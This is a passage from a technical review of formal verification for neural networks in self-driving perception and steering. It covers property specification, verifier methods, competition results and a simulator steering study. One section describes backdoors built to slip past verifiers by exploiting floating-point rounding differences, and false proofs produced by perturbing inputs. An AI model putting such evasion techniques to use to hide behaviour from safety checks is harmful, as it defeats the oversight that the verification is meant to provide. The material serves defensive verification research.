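A formal property would avoid these averages by covering every image in a set. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the standard form:

for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true.

Here f is the network, P describes the inputs that matter, and Q describes an acceptable output. For the pedestrian hazard, P(x) would be "x is an image that the car's camera could record when a pedestrian is in the car's path, at least 27 m away and within the network's range". Q would require the network to report a pedestrian near the pedestrian's true position.

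Nobody knows how to write P as a condition on pixel values. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) observe in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that developers use machine learning for vision because they cannot specify the task clearly. A formula that picked out every image with a pedestrian would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car would not need the network. Q is also difficult, because the pedestrian's true position is not one of the network's inputs. Mitra and colleagues note that network verifiers therefore cannot prove requirements that compare an estimate with the true value.

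Rules for the whole vehicle are easier to write. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes work that expresses safe following distances and overtaking rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold over time. These rules refer to positions and speeds, which a program can compare directly.

P has to be narrower than the set of all possible images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng and colleagues, who worked with Audi, found that if P includes every image, a verifier always produces a counterexample, meaning an input for which the property fails. Their counterexamples were images without texture, unlike anything a camera records on a road, and experts rejected them. Researchers have tried several substitutes for the set they want.

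### Small changes to one photograph

The usual substitute is local robustness within a distance ε of one photograph of a pedestrian. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that verification research has focused largely on this kind of property. This property can be applied to any image and requires no model of the world. If the network also locates objects, the engineer has to add a condition on the position. *VerifIoU* (2024), which covers runway detection from aircraft, requires the network to keep a tight box around the runway.

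But even a small change in the weather can exceed ε. When a cloud covers the sun, every pixel may darken by 30 grey levels out of 255. Setting ε to 30 would include the darker picture, but also a huge number of pictures covered in arbitrary noise, some of which the network would probably get wrong.

Some counterexamples are not errors. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examined this with αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier. In one example, the verifier slightly altered a handwritten 0 that also looks like a 6. It reported a violation because the network then classified the image as a 6, a label a person would accept.

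To estimate how often this happens, Afzal and colleagues used nine other networks in place of a human expert and accepted any answer that at least three of them gave. For one digit-reading network, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) were acceptable by this rule. Checking by hand raised the number to 79, or about 11%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts.) For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the hand check found about 6% acceptable. Most of the counterexamples were therefore real errors, but an engineer should look at each one before treating it as a fault. If the set contains pictures that could reasonably have two labels, even a very good network may fail the property.

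### Changes in brightness, angle or fog

Engineers can describe a particular change to an image with one or two numbers and have the verifier check every value in a range. For example, the brightness of a whole 64-by-64 greyscale image might rise or fall by up to 30 levels. Counting only whole levels, this gives 61 possible images. If each pixel could change by up to 30 levels independently, the number of possible images would have 7,313 digits. Because the smaller set excludes arbitrary noise, a proof can cover a much larger change in brightness than it could if pixels varied independently.

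Rotation is harder because each pixel's value depends on the angle in a complicated way, so the verifier has to use looser bounds. Describing fog takes a formula or a pair of images. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), for example, uses every image on the straight line between a clear simulated frame and a degraded one. These blends only approximate partial fog, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The proof also covers only the specified changes to the selected scenes.

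A generative model, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, makes it possible to verify many scenes at once. Engineers connect it to the perception network, and the verifier checks the combined network for every list in a chosen region. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a region that corresponds to images of right turns and requires the steering command to be a right turn throughout. With a suitable model, an engineer could do the same for pedestrians at a range of distances and in different clothes. However, the guarantee would cover only images the model can generate, which may not include wheelchair users if its training data contained none.

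Simulators give engineers more direct control over the scene, but a simulator's rendering code is much harder to verify than a small network. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that run many simulated scenarios and draw statistical conclusions. They also describe mathematical models of the camera's geometry, which researchers have used for drones that land by camera. Such models can support a proof, but a busy street would be far harder to model.

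### Using a second network to define the set

Audi's network took a camera image and calculated the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. People labelled training images according to whether the road bent strongly to the right. Cheng and colleagues then trained a second, small network, the characteriser, to reproduce these labels from the values in one of the main network's last layers. The property to be proved was that no set of values in that layer could make the characteriser output "bends right" while the main network steered far to the left. The verifier only had to analyse the last layers, not the millions of pixels or the rest of the network.

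The proof still needed limits on the values in that layer. Cheng and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each unit over all the training images, which came from one section of the German A9 motorway. These limits alone were often too loose. If two units each range from 0 to 10 but always stay within 1 of each other, the limits still allow one to be 0 while the other is 10. In some cases, the researchers therefore also recorded the differences between neighbouring units. The proof holds only while the values stay within the recorded limits, so a monitor in the car has to raise a warning when they do not.

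With this method, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, a more plausible mistake, and suspected that the network itself was the reason. The proof depends on the characteriser's accuracy. If the characteriser fails to recognise a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image, so an imperfect characteriser can support only a statistical guarantee.

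This weakness would be especially serious for pedestrians. The characteriser works from the main network's values, so if the last layers of the main network retain no information about a pedestrian, the characteriser cannot detect the pedestrian either. The proof would then leave out the images in which the car fails to brake. In a similar case, the characteriser did hardly better than chance at detecting traffic in neighbouring lanes, probably because the main network had discarded information it did not need for steering.

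### Letting people set the limits

None of these methods determines how much fog or blur a network should withstand. Hu and colleagues based the limit on human performance. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's. They showed about 2,000 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. They altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur and brightness, and rated each change from 0, for no visible loss of quality, up to 1. For frost, people's accuracy held steady for changes rated up to 0.84, so the network's average accuracy must not fall within that range either. A separate requirement is that the network's answers stay consistent, whether or not they are correct, and checking this needs no labels.

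None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. Visual noise reduced the accuracy of the widely used ResNet50 from 99.53% to 99.08%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. ResNet50 still failed because the test requires evidence that accuracy has not fallen. On low-resolution pictures, one classifier lost eight percentage points of accuracy when the contrast changed.

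Hu and colleagues checked these requirements by sampling, so their results are not proofs. But an engineer could convert a human limit into a range of brightness or blur and use a verifier to check that whole range for selected photographs. This would justify the size of the range and fit the UN rules' comparison with a competent and careful driver. The limits apply only to one task and one kind of image, so the experiments would need repeating for pedestrians and for the car's own camera.

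Glancing at a still picture also differs greatly from watching a road. Researchers on driverless trains have another measure of human performance, the distance at which people notice something on the track. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) lists distances from 106 to 320 m for a child-sized target. For a car, engineers could compare such a distance directly with the 27 m the car needs to stop.

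## How a verifier reaches its answer, and when the answer is wrong

Once an engineer writes down a property, a verifier has to determine whether any input the property covers breaks it. It does this by calculating with whole sets of inputs at once. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to illustrate the main methods and small enough to follow by hand.

### A network with two inputs

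The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property is that y never exceeds 1. A person can see that this is true because at least one of the units always outputs zero and the sum is the distance between the two inputs, which cannot be more than 1. A verifier has to establish it by calculation.

Interval arithmetic, which gave the earlier bound of 0.4 for a single unit, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h₂, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic does not track that the two units share their inputs. The sum could reach 2 only if both units output 1 at once, which would need x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 for one unit and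 the reverse for the other.

Linear bounds keep that record. Write z for the sum that enters a unit. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applied to both units, this gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

When the verifier adds the two bounds, the inputs cancel out and y ≤ 1 remains, which proves the property.

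A verifier can also prove y ≤ 1 by splitting into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the same argument holds with the inputs swapped. The verifier can instead cut both input ranges in half, and interval arithmetic alone then proves y ≤ 1 in each of the four smaller squares.

Linear bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a property that is true. Suppose the network has a second output, w = y + x₁ + x₂, and the property is w ≤ 2. The property holds because w is always twice the larger input, and each input is at most 1. But the linear bound on y is 1, so the verifier can prove only that w ≤ 1 + x₁ + x₂, which can be as high as 3. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. When x₁ ≥ x₂, w equals 2x₁, and otherwise it equals 2x₂, so it is at most 2 in both cases.

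### The same steps on a large network

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval arithmetic and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, since they can fail to prove a true property, such as w ≤ 2.

Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but its bounds get looser with every layer. CROWN, the best-known method based on linear bounds, draws a line above and a line below each unit. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN then substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a bound that depends only on the inputs. It needs a backward pass for each hidden layer to find the l and u that the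 lines depend on. A later version adjusts the slopes α to tighten the bounds, which is where the α in αβ-CROWN comes from.

Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with splitting. If the bounds do not prove the property, the verifier picks a unit whose sum could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. The bounds are tighter in each case because the unit is now linear. The verifier drops every case where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. For ReLU networks this is sound and complete, but n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about a billion for 30 units. Splitting the input ranges instead is only practical when there are few inputs, because halving the range of each pixel in a 64-by-64 picture would produce 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ pieces.

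Another approach is to hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. For mixed-integer solving, the verifier gives each unit a switch a that must be 0 or 1. In the small network, where z lies between −1 and 1, the constraints on a unit are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a, h ≤ z + 1 − a.

These constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0, so they describe the unit exactly. The solver then looks for the largest possible y. Reluplex, from 2017, and its successor Marabou are SMT solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic. Reluplex first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints while ignoring ReLU. It then repairs units whose output does not match their input, and splits a unit only if it needs repeated repairs. These solvers are also sound and complete in theory, with the same worst case. They usually suit smaller networks, because they are harder to run on graphics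 processors (GPUs).

NNV3, a verification toolbox that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe, works forward through the network with star sets. A star set is a centre c plus a weighted sum of directions,

x = c + t₁v₁ + … + tₘvₘ,

with linear limits on the weights t. A linear layer only changes the centre and the directions, so the result stays exact. At an undecided ReLU unit, NNV3 can either cut the star in two, which is exact, or replace it with one slightly larger star.

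When time is limited, approximate verification can settle more cases than exact verification. Tumlin and colleagues tried both modes on 20 instances of one property of ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The exact mode proved 8, found 3 counterexamples and reached the 15-minute limit on 9. The approximate mode proved 10, found 3 counterexamples and left 7 undecided, taking 0.7 seconds on average. Interval-based bounds from a commercial library were even faster but proved none.

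NNV3 also has a mode for networks that are too large for the methods above. It samples inputs and computes a set that, with 99.9% confidence, contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of inputs drawn the same way. Checking three properties of a small object detector took about two minutes each. NNV3 uses the same word for success in this mode as for a proof, but the outputs of up to one in a thousand inputs may fall outside the set. That could be acceptable for random camera noise, but it is little help against an attacker, who does not choose files at random.

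| Method | Result for y ≤ 1 | Sound | Complete | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Not proved (y ≤ 2) | Yes | No | About two runs of the network |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | Proved | Yes | No | A backward pass for each hidden layer |
| Branch and bound (αβ-CROWN) | Proved | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n undecided units |
| Mixed-integer and SMT solving (Reluplex, Marabou) | Proved | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks | The same worst case, and harder to speed up on GPUs |
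| Star sets, exact (NNV3) | Proved with two stars | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks | The number of stars can double at each undecided unit |
| Star sets, approximate (NNV3) | Proved | Yes | No | Solving small optimisation problems at each layer |
| Sampling (NNV3) | Supported but not proved | No | No | Thousands of runs of the network |

The "Yes" entries under "Sound" assume exact arithmetic and a verifier without bugs.

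### Why exact answers can take so long

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so better programming will probably never make it fast on every network. A verifier that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. An example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c".

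A network can encode the puzzle. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the choice breaks this clause and 0 if it satisfies it. The network's first output adds up one such unit per clause, so for yes-or-no inputs it is zero exactly when every clause holds. But setting every variable to 0.5 would also make this output zero, so the network needs a second output, which adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. The property "no input makes both outputs zero" is then true if and only if the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that decides the property has solved the puzzle.

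Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case. In the annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), four verifiers solved all 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, within the time limit.

### What the user supplies and what the answers mean

The user gives the verifier a time limit and two files. One contains the network in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks. The other contains the property in VNN-LIB, a language developed for this purpose, and describes the failure the verifier should look for. For the small network, the failure would be a y greater than 1 when x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1.

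The file describes a failure, so "unsat" means that no input fits the description and the property is proved. "Sat" means that the verifier has found an input that fits, so the property is violated. Anyone can check this answer by running the network on that input, though an engineer still has to decide whether it is a real error, as Afzal and colleagues found with their ambiguous digits. "Unknown" or a timeout gives no information about the network, which may be robust or badly flawed. A supplier who reports that 80% of properties were proved should therefore also report how many of the remaining 20% were violated.

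A mistake in the specification file can make a proof worthless. If a typo requires x₁ to be both at least 1 and at most 0, no input fits the description, so the verifier correctly returns "unsat" for any network. A simple precaution is to check that the original photograph or file fits the description.

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, can directly describe a property that compares two runs of a network, which the first version could not. In malware detection, for example, an engineer may want to prove that adding features to a file never lowers its score. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the paper that defines the new version, notes that ONNX has no formal semantics, or precise mathematical account of what each network file computes. The new standard leaves that account to be supplied separately, but two programs can still load the same file and compute slightly different outputs.

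### How much a verifier can do in a few minutes

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. Its regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an undecided instance, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The tools ran on rented machines of equal price, most of which had one GPU. The average time limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark.

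αβ-CROWN won by solving 94% of the instances: it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied a great deal between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Average time limit | Proved | Violated | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware shown as pictures | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 100 seconds | 121 | 29 | 0 |
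| Small colour photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are much smaller, but αβ-CROWN failed on more than a third of them because they contain multiplications and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

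The malware benchmark has become easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, solved 149 of the benchmark's 150 instances. It solved 46% of the whole track, so a user without specialist knowledge or much computing power can already get a fair number of answers. By contrast, no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

More time may help only a little, since in the worst case doubling it allows only one more split. Ladner and colleagues include a test in which αβ-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties, on six networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. About 5% of all runs still timed out, as did 14% of the runs on one network. Another network classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, but its certified accuracy, the share that it classified correctly and αβ-CROWN also proved robust,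 was 66.0%. Timeouts account for about 6.6 points of the 17.5-point difference, and the network was not robust on the pictures that make up the other 11 or so.

### Rounding

All these methods treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so a program that then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. GPUs change the order of additions for speed, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines, or even in two runs on the same machine.

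In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used such differences to produce false proofs. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer solving, and networks trained in the ordinary way to resist small changes. They darkened a picture until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then had MIPVerify find the altered picture that came closest to changing the network's answer. Finally, they randomly changed that altered picture's pixels by less than a millionth until the real program gave a wrong answer.

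Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 pictures with five ways of computing the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a picture that MIPVerify had proved could not exist. With the fastest of the five, which also rounds most heavily, they found one in half of the cases. CROWN was less exposed because its bounds were too loose to prove any of the darkened pictures robust. When they designed the network themselves, they got a false proof from CROWN too.

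Rounding can also cause errors inside the verifier. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network to cause numerical errors in the solvers that some verifiers use. The network contained a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its answers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tested several verifiers on this network in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). Three that rely on optimisation missed the backdoor and a fourth stopped with an error, while those based only on bounds detected it.

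Szász and colleagues then built backdoors that exploit the difference between the verified model and the deployed program. One adds a unit that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. With 64-bit numbers, the unit outputs 1 and the network classifies 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly. With 32-bit numbers, it outputs 0, which activates the backdoor, and accuracy falls to 0.11%. All the verifiers that ran in 64-bit arithmetic missed it. Another backdoor depends on the order of additions. On one GPU, it was active when the program processed one image at a time and inactive when it processed ten together. The verifiers detected this backdoor. They all missed a harder version, but that version did not activate on any of the systems tested.

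How much this matters depends on who built the network. A carmaker that trains its own has little reason to worry about planted backdoors, and an ordinary camera image is very unlikely to fall within a millionth of the point where the network changes its answer. A carmaker that buys a trained network and relies on a verifier's approval is at greater risk, because the supplier could have hidden a backdoor in it. Malware authors could in principle look for files for which a proof only barely holds, but it would probably be easier to make a change the proof doesn't cover.

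### Quantisation and preprocessing

Developers often quantise a network (store its weights with fewer digits) to save memory and time before installing it in a car or on an office computer. This produces a different network, so a correct proof about the original may not hold for the quantised one. For example, if quantisation changed the weight of x₁ in h₁ from 1 to 1.01, the small network could output 1.01, which would violate the property y ≤ 1.

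NNV3 can prove that a property holds for every set of weights within a given rounding error. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a network that reads digits. When they allowed for the rounding error of 8-bit storage in one layer, they proved that the network's answer stayed the same for 69 of 100 pictures, while an earlier method proved this for 13. They varied one layer at a time, whereas developers usually quantise all of them. NNV3 also does not yet model the whole-number arithmetic that quantised networks use.

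Developers can easily overlook the processing applied to an image before it reaches the network. Suppose a developer wants to cover changes of up to 2 grey levels out of 255. The camera software divides each pixel by 255 and then by 0.25, a common way to rescale the values. The correct limit on the network's input is therefore 2/255 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.031. If the developer writes 2/255 in the property file, the proof covers changes of only half a grey level, and because pixels change in whole levels, it covers no altered picture.

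In VNN-COMP's object-detection benchmark, the property concerns the network's raw output and holds if at least one box still identifies the object. In a car, other software would then merge overlapping boxes and discard weak ones, and the property does not guarantee that the right box survives these steps.

Developers can often fix this by building the missing step into the ONNX file. Scaling can be added as a linear layer, which requires almost no extra computation. The step that turns a program file into the 2,381 numbers a malware detector uses is much harder to include, because it is ordinary software that reads headers and counts bytes. A proof about the network covers only what happens after this step, so errors in that software need separate tests or proofs.

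### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs, and a bug in one can go unnoticed for years because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems it solves. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to have counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find. If a verifier claims to have proved a property that has one of these counterexamples, it must be wrong. The benchmark has 206 such cases and revealed bugs in the established verifiers αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou (2023 version).

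In VNN-COMP, the organisers check a reported violation by running the network on the tool's counterexample, but they accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof of a hard problem may therefore earn full marks.

In the 2026 contest, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than αβ-CROWN, and got the maximum score. ACT may use a better method, but it was also penalised for ten answers on other benchmarks. The makers of the transformer benchmark had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there was unlikely to be exposed. Another entrant, SobolBox, looks for the largest and smallest outputs by sampling and reports a proof if none of them breaks the property. Its developer calls these results unsound, but the contest counted 204 of them as correct.

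Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write it in about two months, and it received no penalties in the regular track. If verifiers become this quick to produce, users will need a way to check a proof without trusting the program that found it.

### Checking the proof and the arithmetic

A verifier can write out its proof so that a much smaller program can check it. For the small network, the proof would list the two cases and the inequalities to add up in each. When x₁ ≥ x₂, y equals x₁ − x₂, and adding x₁ ≤ 1 to −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the sums are right, which requires no search, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. However, a proof with a million cases needs a million such entries, and the verifier has to record them as it works. The developers of Marabou and NeuralSAT have published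 methods for producing such proofs, and VNN-COMP's organisers describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

Another option is to prove the verifier's code correct. Researchers have done this for one simple kind of certifier, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. The certifier compares how far the network's top score leads the others with a limit on how fast the scores can change. Earlier, unverified programs used a method that could underestimate this limit, and the researchers showed that such programs could be made to certify inputs that were not robust. The approach works well only for networks trained to suit this check. Nobody has yet proved the code correct for a tool as large and fast-changing as αβ-CROWN.

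Neither remedy helps if the deployed program computes something different from the verified model. One fix is to require a safety margin, such as the correct score winning by at least 0.001. This would probably have ruled out the darkened pictures of Jia and Rinard, which they chose for having almost no margin. However, they warn that no fixed margin is a guarantee, because a network's designer can make its rounding errors as large as they like.

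To give a real guarantee, the verifier has to match the deployed program's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds are safe if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding and order of additions as that program. The developer would then have to fix the processor, the software library and the number of pictures processed together, and repeat the proof after changing any of them. The program would also lose some speed because the GPU could no longer reorder its sums. A car's computer, which the manufacturer specifies, could meet these conditions more easily than a malware detector that runs on millions of different machines.

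Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem more cleanly, because the order of additions doesn't affect the result as long as the numbers fit the available storage. Jia and Rinard recommend heavily quantised networks for this reason. The most extreme kind restricts weights to +1 and −1. VNN-COMP's traffic-sign benchmark includes a network with only such weights, which recognises 81.5% of German signs, compared with 96.5% for a network that also has some ordinary parameters and receives larger pictures. These networks were still not easy to verify within eight minutes, although their arithmetic is the easiest to model exactly.

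## What has been proved about driving networks

Researchers have run verifiers on networks that steer, park, read traffic signs and find the lane. Nearly all of these networks are small, and most have driven only in a simulator or not at all. A proof about one of them means more if someone has also compared it with how the car drives. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, published in September 2026, Menuka Ghalan, Charles Rodgers and Zachary Asher of Western Michigan University made that comparison for steering.

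### Four steering networks in a simulator

Ghalan and colleagues used the open-source driving simulator CARLA to simulate a Tesla Model 3 driving at a constant 20 mph on two roads, a highway loop and an arterial road with tighter bends. A network received a camera image five times a second and set the steering. For each road, they trained one network on clear-weather images only and another on images of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

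Larger networks take longer to verify, so the researchers trained smaller "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" modelled on PilotNet, a steering network that NVIDIA published in 2016. The students drove in the tests, and the verifier analysed only them. With the same number of units, deeper networks gave bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as shallower ones, so the students have few layers.

At points about 14 m apart along each route, the simulator rendered the same view twice, for example once in clear weather and once in fog. The property covers every blend of the two:

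image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), for every s from 0 to 1.

CROWN, the method based on linear bounds, can handle such a set easily because only one number varies. Ghalan and colleagues cut the range of s into 16 pieces and bounded the steering in each.

### From the width of the lane to a steering limit

The simulated lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car can drift by half the difference, 0.668 m or 2.19 ft, before part of it leaves the lane. Suppose the steering is off by a small constant angle δ, in radians. A car with speed v and wheelbase L then turns at a rate of vδ/L. After t seconds it points vδt/L away from the direction of the lane and moves sideways at v²δt/L. Adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives a drift of

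y = v²T²δ / (2L).

With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, a drift of 0.668 m corresponds to a δ of 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. T is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose its value based on the steering errors at which cars on the highway began to leave their lane.

At each point along the route, the verifier bounds how far the steering for a blended image can differ from the steering for the clear one. It then averages these differences. The verifier certifies a network for fog if no choice of blends can push the average beyond 0.84 degrees to either side. An earlier version of the test used the worst single image and rejected networks that drove well, because a brief error that soon reverses barely changes the car's path.

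### Where the proofs agreed with the driving

Four networks in four conditions make 16 cases, and each car drove three laps per case. The difference between a clear image and itself is zero, so the four clear-weather cases are certified automatically and only the other 12 are informative.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear images | Safe, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
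| Highway, trained on all four conditions | Safe, certified | Safe, certified | Safe, certified |
| Arterial, trained on clear images | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, trained on all four conditions | Safe, not certified | Safe, not certified | Safe, certified |

Driving was safe in all five certified cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a method whose certificates were wrong 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of being right in all five.

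The certified case on the arterial road was also very close to the limit. In low sun, the car drifted by as much as 2.19 ft, the whole allowance. The certificate covers only the extra error that low sun causes, and the steering limit allows that error alone to cause the full 2.19 ft of drift. But the same car drifted by up to 1.30 ft even in clear weather. A stricter limit would first subtract that drift from the allowance.

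### A worse result in half the fog

The study's main finding is that the arterial network trained on clear images stayed within the limit for average steering error in full fog and full-strength low sun but exceeded it at partial blends, so testing only the full conditions would have missed both failures. Its average error was 0.69 of the limit in full fog and 1.01 times the limit at a 41% blend. The contrast was greater in low sun, where the error was 0.37 of the limit at full strength and 1.87 times the limit at a 60% blend.

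A network's largest error can easily fall in the middle of a range. For example, a steering error of s − 2 × ReLU(s − 0.5) is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 but reaches 0.5 at s = 0.5. A large network adds up many such terms, so its output can rise and fall many times along a line of blends.

Ghalan and colleagues say the intermediate blends explain why this network left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun. However, all the laps were at full strength, where the calculated error was inside the limit. They therefore show that the car can leave its lane in full fog even when the calculated error is inside the limit. Nobody has yet driven the car at the blends where the calculation predicts it will leave its lane, but Ghalan and colleagues plan to.

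The fog figure is also sensitive to the fitted value of T. Reducing T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would raise the limit by about 2% and bring 1.01 back within it. The low-sun figure is much less sensitive, since T would have to fall to about 1.35 seconds to bring that figure within the limit.

### Safe laps without a certificate

The arterial network trained on all four conditions drove safely in fog and at night, but the verifier certified it in neither condition. The property allows a different strength of fog at each of the 133 points on the route, such as 80% at one point and 20% at the next. If the strength at each point is the one that pushes the steering furthest to the same side, the average error reaches 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found specific strengths that produce these errors, so no sound verifier could have certified either case,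 however tight its bounds.

The simulator, by contrast, applies the same fog to the whole road, and this network stayed within the limit at every strength. Real fog is patchy, but its patches are not placed to mislead a particular network. An engineer might reasonably prefer a property that limits how fast the fog can change along the road.

The test used by Ghalan and colleagues takes an average, so the worst combination is the worst strength at each point. With ten strengths at each of 133 points, running the network on 1,330 stored images would find it. Ghalan and colleagues point out that there are 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive, but that number overstates the difficulty of their test. The proof's advantage over searching the stored images is that it also covers the strengths between the ten.

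### How far the steering results reach

The blends are a rough substitute for the other conditions too. A 50% blend of day and night has half of the daylight and half of the headlights' glare, and a blend with low sun mixes the shadows from two positions of the sun. Ghalan and colleagues had already found that the network can react differently to images that look similar. They tried a standard formula for fog that reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images. Comparing the network's reactions to the blends and to thinner simulated fog would show whether the intermediate results can be trusted.

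They chose both T and the use of an average on the highway, so the agreement there partly results from those choices, although the highway results stay the same over a wide range of T. The arterial road is a fairer test because they kept everything fixed. The proofs matched the driving on that road in four of the six informative cases.

Averaging also hides short errors. Suppose the steering is off by twice the limit at two neighbouring points and perfect elsewhere. By the study's formula, the car would leave its lane in about 1.3 seconds, before it could drive from one point to the next, but the average would be only 4/133, or about 0.03. Errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on another. Either effect could explain how a car with an average of 0.69 left its lane in full fog.

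The low speed also made certification easier, because the permitted steering error falls with the square of the speed. At 60 mph it would be a ninth as large as at 20 mph, or about 0.09 degrees, if T stayed the same. A network certified on this highway at 20 mph might well fail at normal highway speed.

The results on the arterial road may also depend on a lucky training run. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks for that road on all four conditions and had them drive 83 laps under a stricter standard, but none passed. They attribute the difficulty mainly to the road, because changing the size of the network or the resolution of its images did not make fog easy to certify.

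### Traffic signs

No tool in the 2026 contest proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which have to give a sign the same label when every pixel changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that no tool in the 2022 contest could handle these networks. Verifiers have improved since then, but they find counterexamples rather than proofs, and at most nine of the 45 properties can still be true.

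The benchmark covers only three photographs per network, and small changes in brightness may not be the greatest danger. Ladner and colleagues report that the most accurate network recognised 96.45% of German signs but only 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers kept only the types of sign that both countries use. A proof about a German photograph would not cover the change to Chinese signs.

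### Finding objects and judging their distance

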